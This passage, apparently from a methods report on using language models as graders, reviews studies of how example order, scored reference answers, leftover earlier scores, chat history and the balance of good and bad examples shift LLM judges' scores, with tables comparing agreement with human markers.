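The coefficients look small because Yoshida divided the scores by five and rescaled every feature to have a standard deviation of one. Each label comes last in a third of the prompts, so "last is high" had a standard deviation of 0.47 before rescaling. The final column reverses both steps to estimate how scores change when the same three labels are reordered to put a high example last instead of a low one. The GPT-3.5 versions' scores rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 of a point, which is proportionate to a rise of 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. The effect for GPT-4 was close to zero.

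Majority-label bias was much weaker. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, its one significant coefficient has the opposite sign from what the name suggests, since adding low examples slightly raised the scores. On the same conversion, replacing one high example with a low one raised the score by only about 0.06 of a point if the last label stayed the same. The judge may have been contrasting the item with its examples instead of copying their labels.

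If these estimates carry over to a two-example prompt, the order of the examples matters even with one of each kind. Putting the ideal example last instead of the poor one could raise a GPT-3.5 judge's scores for borderline items above a pass mark. Yoshida ran high-then-low and low-then-high prompts but left them out of the regression because there were too few, so the estimates, which come from three-example prompts, are only a guide.

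No single order was best for accuracy either. Yoshida ran a second regression on quadratic weighted kappa, the measure of agreement with human ratings. With a low example in last place instead of a high one, kappa was about 0.09 higher for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and about 0.10 lower for the November version. Yoshida's explanation is that the June version was too generous without examples, so a low example at the end brought its scores closer to the human ratings, while the November version was already too harsh and became harsher. Yoshida acknowledges that this doesn't account for every result, but it shows how a prompt tuned on one version could reduce accuracy on the next.

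The examples' labels and order explained only 20% to 24% of the variation in GPT-3.5's scores for the same essay. Much of the rest probably came from which essays were used as examples. Two teachers could use one good and one bad example in the same order and still get different scores for the same essay.

GPT-4 was steadier, and its June 2023 version had the highest average agreement of the six. But the January 2024 version agreed best with the experts when it had no examples. A better judge may not make the errors that an example corrects in a poor one.

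The order effect seen in GPT-3.5 also appears in a newer model. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 on Austrian school-leaving exams. They had the model guess a grade for each example, then showed it the human grade, before giving it the exam to mark. When five examples ran from best to worst, the model's grades tended to be too low. When they ran from worst to best, it overrated the exams. Mixed orders, such as best, worst and then average, worked less well for good and bad exams. Kubesch and colleagues give no figures for these trial runs, but the direction of the effect matches that in GPT-3.5.

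### Similar essays or a range of quality

The two-example prompt shows the judge the ends of the scale. Another approach is to show it marked work that closely resembles the item, whatever mark that work received. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, compared the two approaches by giving GPT-4 three example essays, either drawn at random from different quality levels or chosen as the most similar to the item. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content.

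Xiao and colleagues report that similar essays consistently worked better as examples, but they give no figures for that comparison. Their published results compare using similar essays with using no examples. With similar essays, average kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.47 on eight sets of school essays from the collection that Kundu and Barbosa used, and from 0.53 to 0.67 on English essays by Chinese students. The change varied widely among the school essay sets, with kappa rising from 0.34 to 0.73 on one and falling from 0.37 to 0.33 on another.

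Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, asked OpenAI models to mark students' short answers from 0 to 100. The prompt contained no examples, five random examples or the five examples most similar to the answer being marked. All the examples were answers to the same question that instructors had already marked. The table gives the correlation between the models' marks and the instructors' marks for GPT-4o and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

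| Questions | Judge | No examples | Five random | Five similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data structures | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Data structures | o1-preview | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Computer networks | GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Computer networks | o1-preview | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| School science | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| School science | o1-preview | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

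Random examples produced most of the improvement in all but one of these rows, and similar examples usually added more. For GPT-4o on the data-structures questions, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) fell from 21 marks to 15 with random examples and to 12 with similar ones. On networks, o1-preview did slightly worse with similar examples, but this may be due to chance because its figures come from only 200 answers.

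An example can make grading much easier for the model if it closely resembles the answer being graded. Many students give nearly the same short answer, so the prompt may include an almost identical answer with an instructor's mark, which the model can repeat. This is more like looking up an earlier mark than learning a grading standard. Such examples should help less with long essays, where near-duplicates are rare, and hardly at all with grant proposals.

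Retrieval also needs a stock of marked work on the same question. The data-structures collection has about 30 marked answers per question, but a teacher who has marked only two essays has too few to choose from. Because the examples change with each item, two items in the same ranking may also be scored against different examples. The correlations suggest that this did little harm to the scoring of short answers, though neither team tested whether equally good answers still received equal scores.

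Kubesch and colleagues compared similar examples with examples that spanned the levels, using full exams. They placed the examples in the prompt without asking the model to guess their grades. Austrian exams use five grades, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Final grade exactly right | Kappa for final grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 0.29 |
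| Best, average and worst | 28.0% | 0.46 |
| The single most similar exam | 30.8% | 0.48 |
| One similar exam at each of the five grades | 28.9% | 0.46 |
| The seven most similar exams | 28.3% | 0.38 |

All four kinds of example beat the basic prompt, but the first three performed almost equally well. With about 100 exams, one grader and mostly a single run of each method, a difference of two or three percentage points is only two or three exams. For long texts, there is some evidence that human-marked examples help, but little evidence that examples similar to the text being graded help more than examples of varied quality. None of these prompts was nearly good enough to replace the human grader.

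### Examples and averaging for journal articles

A judge of journal articles, like a judge of grant proposals, has to work from other-question references. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, tested examples on 2,780 articles from six fields:

- clinical medicine
- public health and primary care
- nursing, dentistry, pharmacy and allied professions
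- psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience
- biological sciences
- agriculture, food and veterinary science

The judges read only titles and abstracts. They used the four-point scale of the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research, in which 1* means nationally recognised and 4* means world leading. Thelwall and Mohammadi tested 13 models, ten of them with examples. The 13 included large commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and downloadable ones of various sizes from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and Magistral families.

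The prompts with examples contained one article at each of the four levels. For each field, Thelwall and Mohammadi picked two articles per level from outside the test set and randomly chose one of each pair for each prompt. They ran every prompt five times and averaged the scores, so the examples usually changed between runs, while the prompt without examples stayed the same.

They compared the resulting rankings with two human standards. The national assessment deleted its scores for individual articles, so one standard gives every article the average score of its department. This weakens any correlation and could reward a judge for preferring the style of certain departments. The other standard is Thelwall's own score for each article, which comes from one person who isn't an expert in these fields.

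Examples raised the rank correlation with Thelwall's scores for six of the ten models, and with departmental averages for nine. If examples made no difference, six or more of the ten models would still improve 38% of the time, and nine or more about 1%. The 1% figure overstates the evidence, because all ten models scored the same articles with examples from the same small pool. Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1 32B improved most. Llama 4 did poorly, perhaps because it sometimes scored the four examples along with the article. Thelwall and Mohammadi call the evidence that examples help weak.

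The evidence for averaging was much stronger. In all 16 comparisons, the average of five scores gave a higher rank correlation than a single score. Rank correlation doesn't count every tie as an error, so this finding also eases the doubt about Lail's result and suggests that averaging recovers some real information about the order of the items.

Examples tended to widen the range of scores that a model gave the same article across five runs. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that this variety, rather than anything the model learned from the examples, may have made the averages more informative. New examples change the model's scoring slightly in each run, so averaging can cancel errors that five identical prompts would share.

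Some of their other observations fit this explanation. With examples, average scores did not tend to fall, and the models still avoided scores much below 3*. If they had learned the scale from the examples, the 1* and 2* articles might have encouraged them to use low scores more often. Gemma 3 27B never seemed to mention the examples in its reports, yet it was among the models that gained most. Its wording did change, with "evaluation" appearing in 98% of its reports without examples and 49% of those with them.

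Other models did compare the item with the examples, but not always usefully. Qwen 3 compared an article on dental materials with a 4* example reporting the discovery of the genetic cause of a disorder. It described the genetic discovery as more fundamental and gave the dental article 3*. A different 4* example might have led to a different score. Written reasoning doesn't prove what determined a score, but this comparison shows how an example's subject could affect the score of an unrelated item.

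A direct test would compare five runs that use one fixed set of examples with five runs that use changing sets. If the gains in this study come from variety, the fixed set should lose most of them. The usual two-example prompt is also a fixed set, so the gains may not apply to it. Changing the pair between runs would restore the variety, provided every item still received the same mix of pairs.

Thelwall and Mohammadi also averaged 23 sets of scores, from the 13 models without examples and the ten with them. This average had a rank correlation of 0.46 with Thelwall's scores, compared with 0.43 for the best single set. The correlations with departmental averages were 0.37 and 0.34. These are moderate correlations, high enough for the scores to inform an expert's ranking but not to replace it. Reasoning models took five to ten times as long as the others and had no clear advantage, perhaps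 because an abstract gives them too little to reason about.

### What middle examples add to the two extremes

Thelwall and Mohammadi considered a two-example prompt with just a 1* and a 4* article, but decided against it because it would do little to help a judge tell 3* articles from 4* ones, and those are the most common scores. The same objection applies to grading a class's thirty essays with one essay scored 10 and another scored 2 as references. Few of the thirty will resemble either reference, so the ranking depends mostly on how the judge separates the essays in between.

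Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, measured how scoring accuracy varies with the quality of the answer. Israeli high-school students had explained how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. An expert marked each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, for a total from 0 to 10. The judge decided each criterion in a separate prompt, and the team took the majority verdict from three calls. GPT-4o's prompts contained between two and ten examples, half meeting the criterion and half failing it.

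The table shows how many of the ten verdicts differed from the expert's, on average, for the smoking question.

| Expert's total | Second human expert | GPT-4o, two examples | GPT-4o, ten examples | GPT-5.2, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.95 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 3.50 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

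With two examples per criterion, GPT-4o graded the best answers almost perfectly but got about a third of the criteria wrong on middling ones. More examples helped most with low-scoring and middling answers, though six worked about as well as ten. The pattern was the same for the anaemia question. The second human expert did not have this trouble with middling answers, so those answers were not inherently ambiguous. The newer GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o with the same number of examples. Using prompts that an earlier team had developed for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the language models on the smoking question and by far the worst on the anaemia question.

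A judge that relied on its overall impression would produce errors like these. If it marked every criterion as met in answers that seemed good and unmet in answers that seemed poor, it would make no mistakes on answers worth 10 or 0 and five on every answer worth 5. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest instead that the best and worst answers give clearer signals, while partial answers need finer judgement.

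Each example in their experiment showed only whether an answer met one criterion, whereas the two-example prompt shows what whole answers worth 10 and 2 look like. The experiment also had no version without examples, so it did not test whether two were better than none. The table counts wrong verdicts, which can cancel out in a total score when a judge wrongly grants one criterion and wrongly denies another.

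Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose letting the model grade the best and worst answers and sending the rest to a person. But the table sorts answers by the expert's total, and a user will have only the model's scores. If the model gives some middling answers a 9 or a 10, those answers will never reach the person. Whether the proposal is safe depends on how often the model's extreme scores are right, and the team did not report the direction of the errors.

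Evidence on adding medium examples is thin and mixed. Yoshida estimated that replacing an earlier high example with a medium one raised kappa by about 0.05 for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, and that replacing a low example with a medium one raised it by about 0.02 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The number of medium examples had no significant effect on agreement in the other four versions.

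Kubesch and colleagues found no benefit from showing the model an example of all five grades instead of only the best, average and worst exams. When the model guessed the examples' grades before seeing the actual ones, kappa for the final grade was 0.40 with three examples and 0.25 with five. They concluded that the extra examples hurt on the longer texts in each exam and helped on the shorter ones, but their full results show lower agreement on the shorter texts too, on all four marking criteria. In another run that used the same five-grade method for the shorter texts, kappa for content was 0.20 instead of 0.06. If two runs of what should be the same method can differ that much, the gap between three examples and five may be mostly noise.

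A middle example may be most useful when it marks the boundary between two grades. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) describes a system that searches for pairs of answers with similar content but different grades. Each example comes with an explanation of why it earned its grade and not the adjacent one. On answers in physics, chemistry and teaching knowledge, this worked better than ordinary retrieval of similar answers, though the explanations may account for some of the improvement. Still, a judge can learn more about where a pass mark lies from essays just above and just below it than from a 10 and a 2.

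Even well-chosen middle examples cover only some of the ways an answer can be half right. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, found that marked examples alone were enough for simple questions, where most students' answers resembled one of them. Answers to harder, open-ended questions were longer and more varied, so the examples were less likely to cover them. The models marked too generously when they had examples but no written marking guide, and did best when they had both.

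## What happens when the reference carries a score

Someone who writes "score 10" and "score 2" beside two examples wants those numbers to influence the judge, but the judge may then give similar numbers to items that don't deserve them. Li and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, noticed this problem in a financial-advice system, where adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. They then tested scored references in a controlled experiment, using references that answered the same question as the item being scored.

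### One reference at each of five marks

The experiment used two collections of model-written answers with human scores from 1 to 5: BiGGen Bench, with 2,780 answers, and FLASK, with 2,001. Both collections already had a reference answer worth 5 for each question. To get references worth 1 to 4, Li and colleagues had one OpenAI model write an answer matching the rubric's description of each score and another check it. If the answer didn't match, the models tried again.

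Five judges then scored the items at temperature 0: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompt defined each mark and required the judge to write feedback before giving a score. It also included one reference with its mark, except in the baseline version, which had no reference.

Adding a 5-point reference changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench. Listing the marks in a different order, or replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, changed between 17% and 24% of them.

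More worryingly, when the reference was marked from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give items a score close to that mark. The items were the same each time, so their scores shouldn't have depended on the reference's mark.

The 5-point reference did not pull scores towards its own mark in the same way. This may be because a full-mark answer works as an answer key, whereas a 3-point answer doesn't show what a better one would contain. A pull towards 5 would also have been hard to see in DeepSeek-V3, which gave more than half of the items a 5 without any reference.

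The experiment can't separate the effect of a reference's score from the effect of its text. Each reference was written to deserve its score, so a lower score always came with a worse answer. Li and colleagues compared scored references with no reference, but not with the same references without scores. The 5-point references also came from the original collections, while the others were new, so they may have differed in style as well as quality. To isolate the score's effect, an experimenter would have to keep the reference text the same and change only the score.

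### A changed score can be a better one

A flip rate of 45.5% counts every changed score, including improvements, such as when a judge gives a good answer a 3 without a reference and a 5 with one. Human scores can be used to check whether the changes are improvements. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the human scores on BiGGen Bench when the prompt had no reference.

| Change to the scoring prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
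|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.509 |
| Marks listed from 5 down to 1 | 0.584 | 0.522 |
| Marks listed in random order | 0.595 | 0.483 |
| Letters instead of numbers | 0.563 | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals instead of numbers | 0.575 | 0.481 |

Three of the four changes slightly raised GPT-4o's agreement with people. More strikingly, listing the marks from 5 down to 1 changed 46.2% of Qwen3 8B's scores. Li and colleagues describe this as corrupting nearly half of them, but the model's correlation with the human scores rose slightly. Although the rise may be due to chance, there is no sign here that the new scores were worse.

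Most of those changes were also small. The mean absolute deviation was 0.53 points across all items, or 1.15 points per changed score. Since a changed score must move by at least one point, at most about 15% of the changes were larger than that. A one-point change still matters to someone near a pass mark, particularly on a five-point scale.

The 5-point reference gave consistently high agreement with people on both collections, higher than no reference or references with lower marks. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a full-mark reference. They also had GPT-4o score every item three times with a 5-point reference and took the majority score. The rank correlation between these scores and people's scores was 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and 0.63 on FLASK, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 for the baseline prompt. Some of that gain may have come from the majority vote rather than the reference.

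References with lower marks did not always make ranking worse either. Adding a reference generally brought GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small into closer agreement with people, even though DeepSeek-V3 was one of the judges whose scores low marks pulled down most. The pull may even have helped DeepSeek-V3, because a judge that gives more than half its items a 5 can't rank those items against each other, and lowering some of their scores would break the ties.

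### Some scores would have changed anyway

Scores vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, so some of the 45.5% flip rate between the two prompts comes from this variation, not from the reference. Li and colleagues did not measure how much scores varied between identical runs.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows how to allow for it. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts, under several versions of the instructions, and Yorke ran every version at least twice. The measure of interest is the excess over rerun noise:

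```
excess = share of outcomes that differ between prompts A and B
         − average of (share that differ when A is rerun,
                       share that differ when B is rerun)
```

In one comparison, telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts. But rerunning the original instructions changed 21.2%, and rerunning the new ones changed 19.3%. The new instructions therefore changed only about 6.7 percentage points more than the 20.25% average of the reruns. Without the reruns, their effect would have seemed about four times as large.

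Nobody has published the equivalent rerun rates for Li and colleagues' prompts. The following table shows how much depends on them, assuming that reruns change the same share of GPT-4o's scores with and without a reference.

| Assumed rerun rate | Excess for a 5-point reference | Excess for changes to rubric order or symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.5 points | 12 to 19 points |
| 10% | 35.5 points | 7 to 14 points |
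| 20% | 25.5 points | −3 to 4 points |

The reference has a substantial effect at any of these rates. The effects of rubric order and score symbols are smaller and much less certain, and at 20% they could be entirely noise.

It is unclear which row is most realistic. Yorke found rerun rates of 17.7% to 21.2% when the prompt had the judge reason before its verdict, but only 2% to 7% when the judge gave the verdict alone. Li and colleagues' judges wrote feedback first, which suggests a rate towards the higher end. But *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found rates from 0.13% to about 10% across four judges that were asked to explain their verdicts. Yorke and Ayyagari both used pairwise judging, so their rates may not apply to scores from 1 to 5. The only safe way to find the rate for a given judge and prompt is to rerun them.

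### Two references at once

Li and colleagues never put a high and a low reference in the same prompt. A reference scored 10 might pull scores up and one scored 2 might pull them down, but even if these effects cancelled on average, they could still distort individual scores.

Suppose a judge moves every score halfway towards 6, the midpoint between 10 and 2. A 9 becomes 7.5 and a 3 becomes 4.5. If the batch averaged 6, its average won't change, but the scores for good and poor work will be closer together. Once the judge rounds to whole numbers, some items that had different scores will tie.

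The judge might instead match each item to the reference it resembles more and give it a score close to that reference's, which would push scores towards the two ends and leave few in the middle. A third possibility is that the last reference has more influence than the first, as the order effects in Yoshida's essay experiment suggest. Each possibility would call for a different remedy, and we can't tell from the results for single references which one occurs.

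Lail and Markham showed the judge high- and low-scoring references together, expecting the references' scores to make its scoring more consistent. But the references answered different questions from the ones being judged, and the study measured only which answer ranked first. An experimenter would need to score the same items with no reference, with each reference alone and with both, then compare the full range of scores to see whether the two references' effects cancel out.

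### An irrelevant score left in the prompt

A more recent experiment, in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the influence of a number because it presented the number without any example text. The experiment imitated software that sends a draft back for revision until a judge accepts it. In such software, the score from one round can easily remain in the prompt for the next.

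They used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent but not exceptional, and the researchers replaced any that seemed uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, using three versions of the prompt:

- The baseline version contained only the task, the text and the rubric.
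- The revision version added a note that the text was a revision.
- The prior-score version added the note, an attempt number and a score for an earlier attempt.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text, and the prompt didn't disclose this to the judge. Each judge scored each text 100 times with each version at each of four temperatures, for 192,000 calls in all. Averaging over so many calls makes the scores precise enough that rerun noise can't explain a sizeable difference between versions, as it could with a single run of each prompt.

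The table compares the prior-score version with the baseline. The intervals allow for the particular choice of texts.

| Judge | Average change in score (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | Change in share of scores at or above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 points |
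| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though two of them barely changed. Claude's scores fell by the equivalent of about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4.1's by about 0.8. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points because many of the texts scored close to the pass mark.

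Choosing a more capable judge did not prevent these shifts. Li and colleagues recommend larger models because their scores changed less when the rubric changed. Here, scores from two of the strongest models shifted most, while those from Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. A capable model may be better at using everything in its prompt, including a number it should ignore. But size doesn't explain the results within the Llama family, where scores from the smallest of the three models shifted most and those from the middle one least.

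The earlier score may not have caused the whole shift, because the prompt that included it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number. One test added these details in stages. GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included the attempt number and earlier score. The note about revision accounted for nearly a third of the drop. A fairer control would contain the same fields but replace the score with an irrelevant number.

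Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried earlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 on that piece of writing, and the value made almost no difference. They suggest that the presence of an earlier score matters more than its value, at least below the pass mark. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary in their study, the score it gave rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score, so going from 1 to 3.9 would raise it by almost 0.8 of a point. Because the two texts gave different results, we can't predict from them how changing the earlier score would affect a third.

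All of the earlier scores were below 4, so the experiment also can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the judge's scores by as much. The shift may even be reasonable, since a human marker might look harder for faults in a text that failed last time. It is a problem here because the earlier scores were random and the judge was supposed to assess the text on its merits.

### Telling the judge to ignore the number

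Kapetanovic and colleagues tried telling GPT-4.1 not to let the earlier score influence its score for the summary. The prior-score version lowered the judge's score by 0.43 of a point without this warning and by 0.46 with it. With the warning, the value of the earlier score no longer made any difference, but its presence still did. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

The warning worked better when the judge had to choose a category. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three classes by whether they complied with the rules, and the prompt sometimes included a wrong label from an earlier check. On 219 messages, the wrong label reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. A user who adds such a warning to a scoring prompt would still need to test it, because it failed on the only scoring task in this study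 that included it.

### When the number is right

Pulling a judge's scores towards a number can improve them if the number is informative. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) gave judges a suggested score for each research paper they assessed. Specialist reviewers had marked the 98 papers, which came from the health professions, from 1 to 4. When the suggestion was the reviewers' own mark, the judges matched that mark more often in all seven set-ups. Accuracy for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 64% to 84%.

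Giving a judge the right answer helps, as expected, but the judges seldom copied it. In a separate check, Preiss and Yang suggested each of the four marks in turn for every paper, and the final score matched the suggestion 31.9% of the time. A judge that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score would have matched 25% of the time. The correlation between suggested and final scores was 0.32, so the suggestions influenced the scores but fell far short of determining them.

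In a two-example prompt, each score belongs to an example, so it can't reveal the score of the item being judged. The judge can still use it to gauge how harsh the user's scale is, if the user chose the score with care. A 2 that a teacher has already given a real essay under the class's marking guide is more useful for this than a 2 typed in because the example looks bad.

### Grades from earlier items in the same chat

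Users can also add scored examples by accident. A teacher who pastes one essay after another into the same chat leaves every earlier essay and its grade in the model's context. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 reports by software-engineering students. Grok 4.1 Fast graded the reports separately, then in one continuous chat in alphabetical order, and then in reverse order. The team ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

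The chat history shifted the grades by more than chance would explain, and it also changed the students' ranking. The team measured agreement between sets of grades with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that both sets place the students in the same relative positions. The correlation was 0.37 between separate and alphabetical grading, and 0.51 between separate and reverse grading. When Grok graded all 180 reports in the course separately on different occasions, the correlation between single runs never fell below 0.67. The two lower figures compare averages of three runs, which should agree better than single runs. Rerun noise is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although the smaller set of reports may have contributed.

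There is less evidence that the history made the grades worse. Zhou and colleagues checked how many of the reports with low human grades appeared in the bottom fifth of Grok's ranking. With separate grading, 41.7% did, compared with 33.3% and 25% in the two continuous chats. That is about five, four and three reports out of twelve, too few to settle the question.

Grading a class in one continuous chat is unfair because the model sees no earlier grades when it scores the first student's report and 49 when it scores the last. A fixed pair of references at least treats everyone alike, provided that each report goes into a new chat.

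### Writing "2/10" beside the poor example

None of these experiments isolates the effect of attaching "2/10" to a poor example in a two-example prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues' score was for an earlier attempt at the text being judged, which makes it more relevant than a score for a different text. Li and colleagues' low scores were for other answers, but those answers were also poor, so the effect of the scores can't be separated from the effect of the answers. Together, the results make it plausible that the "2" will lower some scores, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

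Scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment shifted by very different amounts, which can change a ranking in a way that an equal drop for every item would not. Averaged over the eight judges, code reviews lost 0.05 of a point, while factual answers lost 0.34. Claude's wide interval also suggests that its shift varied a great deal from one text to another. Thirty essays on the same question are more alike than code reviews and short stories, so their scores may shift more evenly, but nobody has checked.

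Labelling the ideal example "10" is better supported when the example answers the same question, since a full-mark reference gave the best agreement with people. No comparable evidence supports putting a low mark on the poor example. Calling it just "a poor answer", without a number, might reduce the pull while keeping whatever the judge learns from the text. But the judge would then have no information about how low the user's scale goes.

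A user can test this by scoring a real batch with three versions of the prompt: one that keeps the "2/10", one that changes it to "3/10", and one that removes the number but keeps the example. Running each version twice shows how much the scores vary when the prompt stays the same. For thirty essays, this takes 180 calls. If changing the 2 to a 3 moves essays across the pass mark or changes their ranking more than a rerun does, then some students' results depend on whether the teacher happened to write a 2 or a 3.

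## The balance of good and bad examples

A poor example is still labelled as poor after its "2/10" is removed, so the number of good and bad labels in a prompt might affect a judge even without scores, as it affected GPT-3 in 2021. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on a judge that answers only yes or no. Three good examples and one bad one made it accept far more answers, while one good and three bad made almost no difference. This favours the two-example prompt, which has one of each, but the paper also suggests that results depend heavily on which examples the user picks.

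### Four examples in three proportions

LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B, a model that answers questions about video clips, produced the answers. The questions came from two public collections: NExT-QA, where the correct answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had no access to the videos. It compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher probability.

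The judge's prompt also contained four examples, each with a question, the correct answer, a model's answer and a verdict. The examples came from questions other than the one being judged. Unlike a grants officer's judge, this one also had the correct answer to every question it judged. Ahmad and colleagues used four sets of examples. One had one acceptance and three rejections, two were evenly split, and one had three acceptances and one rejection.

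They had the judge assess the same 200 answers from each collection with every set of examples, to isolate its behaviour. Two people marked these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

| Questions | Accepted and rejected examples | Judge accepted | Human consensus accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
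| NExT-QA | 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 and 2 (set A) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 and 2 (set B) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 and 3 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 and 2 (set A) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 and 2 (set B) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 and 1 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

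When the judge was shown mostly accepted examples, its acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With the other example sets, its rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus on NExT-QA and 2.5 points on MSVD-QA. The human consensus was to reject 87 of the NExT-QA answers, but the judge shown mostly accepted examples accepted 66 of them.

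Yet the judge did not make more mistakes in total. On NExT-QA it made 73 with mostly accepted examples and between 63 and 82 with the other sets, but nearly all of the 73 were in the same direction. Someone who checked only how often the judge agreed with people would have missed the problem.

The close match between the other sets and the human consensus may depend on how disagreements between the two people were settled. They disagreed on 30 of the NExT-QA answers, and Claude's verdicts matched those of the more lenient person. If that happened every time, siding with the stricter person instead would have cut the human acceptance rate from 56.5% to 41.5%, and even the balanced judge would have looked lenient. The jump from about 55% to 86% isn't affected by those disagreements, because both figures are the judge's own acceptance rates.

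### Why three bad examples made so little difference

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards answering yes. Accepted examples strengthen this bias, while rejected examples must first offset it.

Other studies have also found that language models lean towards accepting the answers they judge. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had models check answers to trivia questions against reference answers. They assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict some of the time and otherwise guesses, and they estimated how often it guesses "correct". A judge with no lean would do so half the time, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 82%. The 70-billion-parameter version had the same estimate, although it guessed less often, so the lean isn't confined to small models. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check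 feedback on faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

The same measure can be calculated from Ahmad and colleagues' counts by dividing the share of wrong answers accepted by the sum of that share and the share of right answers rejected. With balanced examples, it is 0.54 or 0.55 on NExT-QA and between 0.61 and 0.67 on MSVD-QA, which indicates some lean towards yes on both. The lean was slight on NExT-QA, but the extra accepted examples had the larger effect there, so the size of the lean can't be the whole explanation.

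How close the judge is to changing each verdict also matters. Suppose ten answers have the following margins between "Yes" and "No", where a positive margin means the judge accepts the answer.

```
Accepted:  +3.0  +2.8  +2.5  +2.1  +1.8  +1.4
Rejected:  −0.3  −0.5  −0.8  −2.0
```

If mostly good examples add 1 to every margin, three rejections become acceptances, but no verdict changes if mostly bad examples subtract 1. This is because the acceptances were firm and most of the rejections were close calls. If the acceptances had been close calls too, the bad examples would have lowered the acceptance rate. A more lopsided set, such as nine bad examples and one good one, might lower it even with firm acceptances.

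Ahmad and colleagues did not record these margins, so nobody knows whether the judge's verdicts followed this pattern. The bad examples may also have influenced the judge less than the good ones did. The researchers present their explanation as an interpretation that fits the results and say that recording the margins would test it.

### How much rests on one set of examples

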